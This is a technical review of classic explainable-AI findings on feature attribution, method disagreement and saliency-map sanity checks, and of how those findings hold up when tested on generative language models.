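# Which Findings of Classic Explainable-AI Research Hold for Generative Models

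## Classic explainable AI and how generative models differ from classifiers

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Through the 2010s, most of its methods explained trained classifiers, which take an image, a text or a row of a table and return a score for each label on a fixed list. A film-review classifier, for example, returns the probability that a review is negative. The classic explanation of such an output is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers usually display these scores as highlighting on the image or text, called a saliency map.

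Researchers accepted early saliency methods largely because the maps looked convincing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a series of methods whose inventors compared the maps by eye, and later experiments that cast doubt on the methods' reliability. Most of those experiments date from about 2017 to 2022, and many methods did badly in them. By 2020 the doubts were common enough to influence the field's terminology. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his study of a network's internal circuits from saliency methods.

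*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still recommends attribution for triage, debugging and first-pass audits, but warns that it is not enough on its own when someone needs to know what the model computed internally. Most of the classic experiments used classifiers, while the models people now want to debug mostly generate text. This report covers ten of the old findings and what happened when researchers tested them on generative models.

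### Four ways to score the words of a review

Suppose a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of "negative" to the sentence "The acting was not good and I dozed off". Which words produced that probability?

The simplest method uses the plain gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this rate for every pixel of an image with respect to one class score, and ranked the pixels by its size. A small change to a high-ranking pixel moves the score a lot. Words can't be changed slightly, so for text the calculation uses each word's embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts it. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) shows the result for real film reviews. The method takes little compute, since a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients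 for all the inputs.

A gradient score can also miss the word that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. A review classifier's output can flatten in the same way when it is already near certainty, and "dozed off" may then get a score near zero even though it determined the classification.

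Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank baseline input to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $i$ indexes one number in the input. $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The baseline can be a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. For the flat function above, the method returns 1, the full change in output.

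Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the real review gets 0.9 and the blank one 0.5, the word scores sum to 0.4. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its type to meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of requirements that only Integrated Gradients meets.

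*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which needs no gradients or other access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The explanation is the weight that the linear model gives each word, and it describes the classifier only in the neighborhood of this one review.

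The same paper illustrates why people wanted such a tool. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which features could be added. With $N$ the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, it is

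$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley values are easy to compute by hand if the review is shortened to "not good". Suppose the classifier's probability of "negative" is 0.5 with no words, 0.6 with only "not", 0.1 with only "good" and 0.9 with both. Adding "not" first raises the probability by 0.1, and adding it after "good" raises it by 0.8, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. For "good", the two effects are −0.4 and +0.3, which average to −0.05. The two values sum to 0.4, the difference between the probabilities with both words and with none. The score for "good" is near zero because two large effects nearly cancel, so a word that a map leaves unhighlighted may still strongly affect the output.

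Nobody computes exact Shapley values for a long text, because the number of subsets doubles with each added word and passes a million at twenty words. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which estimates the values. It showed that LIME and several other methods share one form, a sum of separate effects for separate features. It also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when the altered copies are weighted in a particular way.

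All four methods return a number per word, but the numbers can mean different things. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues considered a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. They conceded that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the more general point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type depends on assumptions, such as what counts as an absent feature and what to compare the input with.

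### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) includes LIME and SHAP maps for a very negative review of a Steven Seagal film. Both methods picked out mostly neutral words, and LIME marked "plot" and "acting" as signs of a negative review. The maps look wrong, but the classifier may actually depend on those words, as the newsgroup classifier depended on "Posting". Inspecting the maps more closely cannot show whether it does.

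Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be one without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

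They therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by treating highlighted punctuation as a sign of error, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier worked.

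Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes, or compare the explanations of two models that make identical decisions. Each test relies on a disputable assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something and a critic can always find a counterexample. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This standard is more useful, and it matters a good deal once the model changes from a classifier to a chatbot.

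### What changes when the model writes text

A generative language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is a classification, with the model's vocabulary as the list of labels. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, note that any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain any single token. To explain a whole answer, researchers can add up the logarithms of the factors and attribute the total, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does. However, Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most attribution methods were developed for a different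 kind of architecture and miss much of how generation works.

One difficulty in explaining generated text is that every token the model writes becomes input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model reaches "noir", its input contains the English sentence and its own "Le chien est", and an attribution method can credit both. In a test on 120 short questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%, so it is not obvious exactly what an attribution explains. Ignoring the model's own tokens does not solve the problem because, as Walker and Ewetz point out, part of the prompt's influence passes through them.

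The output is also open-ended, so a chatbot can express in thousands of ways a judgment that a classifier expresses with one label. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "it is a positive review" and "the audience thinks the movie is great", which express the same judgment. Removing a word from the prompt may lower the probability of the first sentence only because the second has become more likely. An attribution would count that as an effect, although the judgment has not changed. Sampling is a further complication, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Longer answers also take more computation to explain. Integrated Gradients, for example, needs its full set of steps for each token of the answer.

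After the first round of training, developers also commonly tune assistants on human ratings of answers, and people tend to rate highly what reads well. Training a review classifier on labels does not reward it for sounding convincing. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe asking ChatGPT to summarize a paper they had written. It invented author names, which they spotted at once. It also added a third part, "cultural", to their two-part framework, and the addition was plausible enough that one of them nearly missed it.

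A generative model can write a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an answer, such as why it called a review negative. Classic attribution methods have no counterpart to this. Jacovi and Goldberg had already considered systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, generates a justification for a classifier's decision. They concluded that such text is likely to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. Having the model write the justification itself does not obviously guarantee faithfulness either.

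### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Different kinds of language models behave quite differently on the same review. A base model has learned only to predict text, so given the review alone, it will probably add more complaints about the film. To get a classification, an experimenter adds something like "Sentiment:" at the end and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

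An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, has had further training to follow requests. It will answer a direct question about the review and give reasons for its answer if asked. The extra training changes the model's internals as well as its behavior. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction tuning led models to encode more relations between words that involve instructions.

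A reasoning model has usually had that tuning and has also been trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing is called its reasoning trace. Unlike a justification given afterwards, the trace is part of the input from which the model produces its answer, so it can affect the answer. Testing is needed to establish whether it does, and whether the trace includes everything else that affected the answer.

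### How to judge an old finding on a new model

A repeat of a classic experiment keeps the original manipulation and measurement but changes the model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, provide a borderline example. They trained GPT-2, a small generative language model from 2019, on film reviews in which certain actors' names gave away the label. When they put an actor associated with negative reviews into positive ones, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84% to 54%. Planting a false clue in the training data is an old classifier experiment, and they repeated it on a generative model, but they measured only the model's scores for two label tokens, "A" and "B". The result is adequate evidence about the architecture, but we can infer little from it about a model writing three paragraphs.

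An analogue keeps the original study's question but changes the manipulation or the measurement, for instance by scoring a written justification instead of a saliency map. Analogues are often the only option. They can support a verdict, but less firmly, because a different result may come from the new measurement rather than the new model.

Each finding gets one of four verdicts. It holds if tests on generative models give the same result. It holds in changed form if the main result survives but differs in size or in the conditions it requires. It fails if a reasonable test gives a contrary result. It is not tested if a search found no published test, which isn't evidence for or against the finding. The verdict applies to the finding, not the method, so if the finding is that a certain kind of map is unreliable, "holds" means the map is unreliable for generative models too.

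A verdict also covers only the kinds of model that researchers have tested. Gradients and internal activations are available only to people who have the model's weights, and Ehsan and Riedl point out that the big commercial assistants run behind interfaces that hide both. Outside researchers therefore work mostly with open models, often small ones. Walker and Ewetz, for example, used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If faithfulness varies with the model and the task, as Jacovi and Goldberg expected, a result on a small base model may not hold for a current assistant, which is far larger, has had instruction tuning and may write pages of reasoning before it answers.

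## Disagreement between attribution methods

Different attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model decision, such as a rejected loan application. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens and asked data scientists what they do about it.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 said they almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had come across disagreements. Almost all of them ignored differences in the size of the scores, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides the model's output among the features. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against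 the decision. One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Four of them compare the top *k* features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features that hold the same position in both.
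- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two measures compare how two explanations order a whole set of features. Spearman rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, so two random orders score about 0.5.

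With seven features and *k* = 5, any two lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Rank agreement is very strict. If one method ranks four words A, B, C, D and another ranks them E, A, B, C, the lists share three of four words, but rank agreement is zero because no word is in the same position in both.

The study covered plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP based on LIME's regression). It also covered gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The tabular datasets were COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has twenty for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers also applied attribution methods to a news-topic classifier and an image classifier.

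For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has more features. On news text, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large regions of the picture, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

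Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until adding more made no significant difference, and they computed exact Shapley values for the COMPAS dataset.

They then showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which explanation they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, choosing by intuition selects the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

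Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favorite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, is 12 of these 14 people.

### A case where every method is right

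Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Take the function $f(a,b)=\max(a,b)$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Setting either input to the baseline leaves the output at 1, so a method that deletes inputs one at a time gives both a score of zero. Shapley values average each input's contribution over both orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets one half.

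Deletion measures what the output would lose without one input, while Shapley values divide the credit for the whole output. If $b$ is 0.9 instead of 1, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Score for $a$ = 1 | Score for $b$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Deleting one input | 0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Integrated Gradients gives $b$ no credit because $a$ is the larger input everywhere on the path from the baseline. Shapley values give $b$ nearly half the credit because $b$ by itself would have produced an output of 0.9.

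Deletion and Shapley values can also disagree about how much credit each web source deserves for an AI search engine's answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a way to assign this credit. A language model rates how well each source supports each key point in the answer, and only the best available source counts for each point. If two sites tie as the best source for a point, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so deletion gives neither any credit for that point, even though the answer needs one of them. Shapley values split the credit between them, which seems fairer if the aim is to pay the sites.

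A user who sees only that each input scored one half can't tell whether deleting $a$ would change the output. The function $(a+b)/2$ also gives each input a Shapley value of one half when both are 1, but for this function, deleting either input halves the output.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this kind of ambiguity for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, which means their scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, which may be an average over many inputs. A method is linear if adding two models together adds their scores. When a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score then comes from its own function. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, in which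 a model can change shape near an input without changing the quantities that determine the scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

A model with one feature shows why the result follows. Suppose a lender's approval score depends only on income, and is 0.5 at the baseline income and 0.8 at the applicant's income. In one model, the score rises steadily with income. In another, it rises to 0.9, then falls through 0.8 at the applicant's income. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.3 in both models. Yet a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second.

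Suppose someone reads the attribution and concludes "more income would help" with probability $p$. The attributions are identical, so $p$ is the same for both models. The person is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1-p$ for the second. They could do equally well by flipping a weighted coin and ignoring the attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. In general, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing across the class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to describing a model's behavior near an input, finding features it should not rely on, and advising people how to get a different decision.

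This worst-case result does not show that attributions are useless for a typical trained model, and it does not cover simple classes such as linear models, where the score and the slope are directly related. Plain gradients, which are not complete, can answer questions about very small changes. The most practical alternative is to test the model directly. The lender can easily answer the applicant's question by entering a higher income and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the task is specific, repeated runs like this can do better than many complex attribution methods.

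Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Two complete and linear methods could agree on every input and both still fail to reveal how the model behaves. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different theorem, about disagreement between models. When two features carry almost the same information, equally good models may rely on different ones. In that case, no full ranking of the features can be both faithful to each model and the same for all of them.

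### One method, several answers

With generated text, disagreement can start before anyone runs a second method. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, which together make up an "Attribution Contract":

- the score to explain, such as a token's probability or its logit (the raw number from which the model calculates the probability)
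- what to hold fixed
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole passage
- the process that generates the text, such as writing from left to right or refining a whole draft in steps
- the features that can receive credit

In the earlier example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective like "noir" likely. If the analyst holds the French words fixed and lets only the prompt receive credit, most of it goes to "black". The model still reads the fixed words, but Integrated Gradients does not vary them along its path. Explaining all four French words at once gives a third attribution map, and each of the three is a correct answer to a different question.

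Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and let all tokens receive credit. The model's own earlier tokens got 29% of the credit, the question got 25%, and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) got 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that format the conversation, much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which has no content. When only prompt tokens could receive credit, their order changed as well as their totals. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only a little over half of their top five tokens.

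Even the choice of score affected the ranking. Rankings for a token's logit and for the logarithm of its probability had a correlation of 0.57. The probability also depends on other tokens' logits, so a word that raises the logits of "noir" and "blanc" equally can matter for one score and not the other. Rankings for the probability and for its logarithm had a correlation of 0.47, although the two quantities always rise and fall together. Their gradients at any point differ only by a scaling factor, but that factor changes along the path Integrated Gradients follows, so the method weights the steps differently for each score.

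Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the prompt didn't matter because an attribution method gives most of the credit to the model's own tokens. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarizing a document, and the attribution for the invented word falls mostly on the words just before it. A developer might conclude that the document had no effect and adjust how the model generates text. But a misleading passage in the document may have led the model to write those earlier words. To find that passage, the developer needs an attribution that assigns credit only to the document.

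Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, traces influence back through the generated text. For each generated token, it scales the scores of the earlier tokens so that they sum to 1. It then passes the credit given to any generated token back to the tokens that influenced it, until all the credit reaches the prompt. If 0.6 of the credit for "noir" goes to "chien", and all the credit for "chien" goes to "dog", then "dog" receives that 0.6. To keep the calculation stable, CAGE discards negative scores, so it can't show that a word made an output less likely.

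### Missing credit in mixture-of-experts models

Integrated Gradients also had a problem with completeness on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Some of the model's layers contain many blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves gradually from a blank input to the real one, the router may switch to different experts, and each switch can make the output jump.

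Adding up gradients along a path misses any jump in the output, because a jump has no gradient. If the output rises smoothly by 1 along the path and jumps by another 1 when the router switches experts, the true change is 2, but the gradients add up to 1, so the scores account for only half of the change.

On 60 questions, Nguyen found that the median gap between the summed scores and the true change was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. More steps should normally shrink the gap steadily. When Nguyen forced the router to keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the gap fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models, from the Qwen and Mixtral families, behaved similarly in pilot tests. The scores still contained useful information, since their ranking beat random orders for 91% of the explained tokens in a test that deleted the highest-ranked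 tokens first.

Nguyen points out that the impossibility theorem assumes completeness, so it does not apply to Integrated Gradients on such models, where the attributions fail to account for part of the output. This failure does not make the method more informative. Exact Shapley values depend only on outputs, not gradients, so they remain complete on these models and the theorem still covers them.

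### Comparisons on generative models

*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) is the closest repeat of the original measurements and compared methods on news summarization. The highest rank correlation, 0.64, was between attention weights (which show how strongly a model draws on each token) and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activations with those for a baseline input. LIME and attention weights had a correlation of 0.1, and their pairwise rank agreement was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from random rankings. LIME was the outlier in this study, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found that it agreed with other methods better than KernelSHAP did.

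Evidence on instruction-tuned models is less direct. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* had two instruction-tuned Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. It then measured how far each explanation depended on the same words of the question as the answer did, separately with LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients. The two methods gave quite different results. For the larger model on one set of questions, the average correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. Training a model to write explanations that scored better under one method did not improve their scores under the other.

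Each of these correlations compares an answer with its explanations under a single method, so none compares the two methods' rankings of words. The two runs also did not explain exactly the same answers, because the model answered 71% of the questions correctly in the LIME run and 67% in the other. The results therefore suggest that the methods disagree about which words matter most, but do not measure how much they disagree.

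Walker and Ewetz's experiments show that the attribution method that does better on one model can be a poor choice for a similar one. They added irrelevant sentences to math problems, so they knew which sentences the model needed, and measured the percentage of needed sentences that received roughly a fair share of the credit. On a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the figure was 55% for Integrated Gradients and 24% for a method that blanks out one sentence at a time. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Integrated Gradients fell to 16% while the blanking method reached 26%. CAGE raised the blanking method to 42% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger one, but did not improve Integrated Gradients on the larger model.

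### Should the methods agree at all?

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods conflict, the user has to decide which method's assumptions suit the problem, because it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct. The max function supports this view, and so does a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature. The second also accounts for how far the feature is from zero or from a baseline, so it comes closer to measuring the feature's contribution.

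Low agreement may also be less harmful than it appears. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that two methods for tracing outputs to training examples can have a low rank correlation and still be good substitutes for each other in a practical task.

However, some disagreement seems to come from flaws in the methods. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two text classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 tokens with random labels. No token could help predict the label, so over many strings an unbiased method's top-ranked token should appear equally often at every position. For strings of periods and commas, the departure from this, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 and 0.66 for plain gradients on the two classifiers, and 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. However, Integrated Gradients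 tended to rank periods above commas. In all six combinations of classifier and data, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the most biased.

Gradients would mislead a user looking for the words that determined a decision, even if the classifiers really were more sensitive at some positions. The study covered only classifiers, but the large share of credit that OLMoE's start marker received looks like a similar problem.

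Much of the disagreement between attribution methods therefore arises because they measure different things, but knowing this does not help users much. Most of the practitioners in the 2022 study could not say which quantity they needed, and they treated the methods as competing answers to the same question. Stating the question precisely, as Nguyen recommends, removes the disagreements that come from comparing different quantities. Resolving any that remain requires testing the methods' faithfulness, and results from one kind of model may not hold for another. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found that attribution methods were generally less effective on an instruction-tuned model than on a version of the same model fine-tuned for the task.

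### Verdicts

The empirical finding that attribution methods often disagree about the same output **holds in changed form**. Methods still disagree on generated text, and a single method can also give conflicting rankings depending on which score it explains and which tokens can receive credit. The evidence comes from summarization and from open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence is indirect for instruction-tuned models, and Nguyen does not specify whether the OLMoE model was the base or the instruction-tuned version. A brief search found no published study that compared methods word by word on instruction-tuned or reasoning models.

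The impossibility theorem holds for base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models because a token's probability is a function of the input embeddings and the proof does not depend on how developers trained the network. The theorem covers any complete and linear method, so it does not cover Integrated Gradients on mixture-of-experts models when the router can switch experts along the integration path. The proof gives no estimate of how often attributions mislead people about the language models they use.

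## Randomizing the model's weights

When attribution methods disagree about a decision, users need a way to rule out bad ones. At a minimum, an explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model learned. A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a method returns much the same saliency map after researchers replace the weights with random numbers, the map cannot have shown anything the model had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test based on this idea, and some popular methods failed it.

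### Saliency maps of a randomized network

They mainly tested Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They replaced the weights of the block nearest the output with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps, then did the same for the next block down, continuing through 17 stages until the network had no learned weights left. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. They also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

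The methods included plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, and three methods used mostly on images. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but discards the negative ones on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. GradCAM makes a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that heat map by the Guided Backpropagation output.

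The researchers compared the maps from before and after randomization using rank correlation, both with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look, and compared the edges in the two maps.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still highlighted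 the bird, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the label had become arbitrary.

The bird remains visible because both methods multiply a gradient by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. Even a random gradient therefore gives a map shaped like the digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation. For a digit classifier trained on random labels, versions of Integrated Gradients that multiply by the input still produced maps that kept the digit's shape, while versions without that step produced maps that looked random.

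Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may easily conclude that the network recognized the bird by its outline.

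A very small network shows where the edges come from. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$g_{r,c} = \sum_{u,v} w_{u,v}\, s_{r+u,\,c+v}$$

where $u$ and $v$ each run from −1 to 1, $w$ holds the filter's nine weights, and $s$ is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, every pixel has the same pattern of ones and zeros around it, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, and so does the gradient. This is true even if the filter's weights are random.

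The same paper also proposed a test that randomizes the training data. The researchers shuffled the labels on the images of digits and clothes, then trained networks until they had memorized over 95% of the random labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. If a method explains how images relate to their labels, its maps for such a network should differ from its maps for one trained on the true labels. The maps from Gradients, SmoothGrad and GradCAM did change. Those from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input changed mainly in sign, and Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The paper compares the test to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanations stay the same after that, they did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

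### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may have determined some of these results. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network may too. Similar maps from the two networks could then both be correct.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on other parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps highlighted the photograph that determined the label. Plain gradients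 did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores the model, but they argue that the test, done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish one method from another.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began by blurring the image regions that each method ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did better on this test than plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worst on the weight randomization test.

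One reason is that the randomization test rewards noise. For each pair of patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM compares their averages and multiplies the result by this term:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

Here $\mathrm{var}$ is a patch's variance, $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the term very small. A method that scattered random dots over the picture would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients may have passed partly because gradients in deep networks are noisy.

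Another reason is that randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that when random weights let the strong group raise the next unit's value, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of raising it more.

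Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the scores for its 1,000 labels stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The explanation also barely changed, as it should have, given the similar scores. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects an explanation at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

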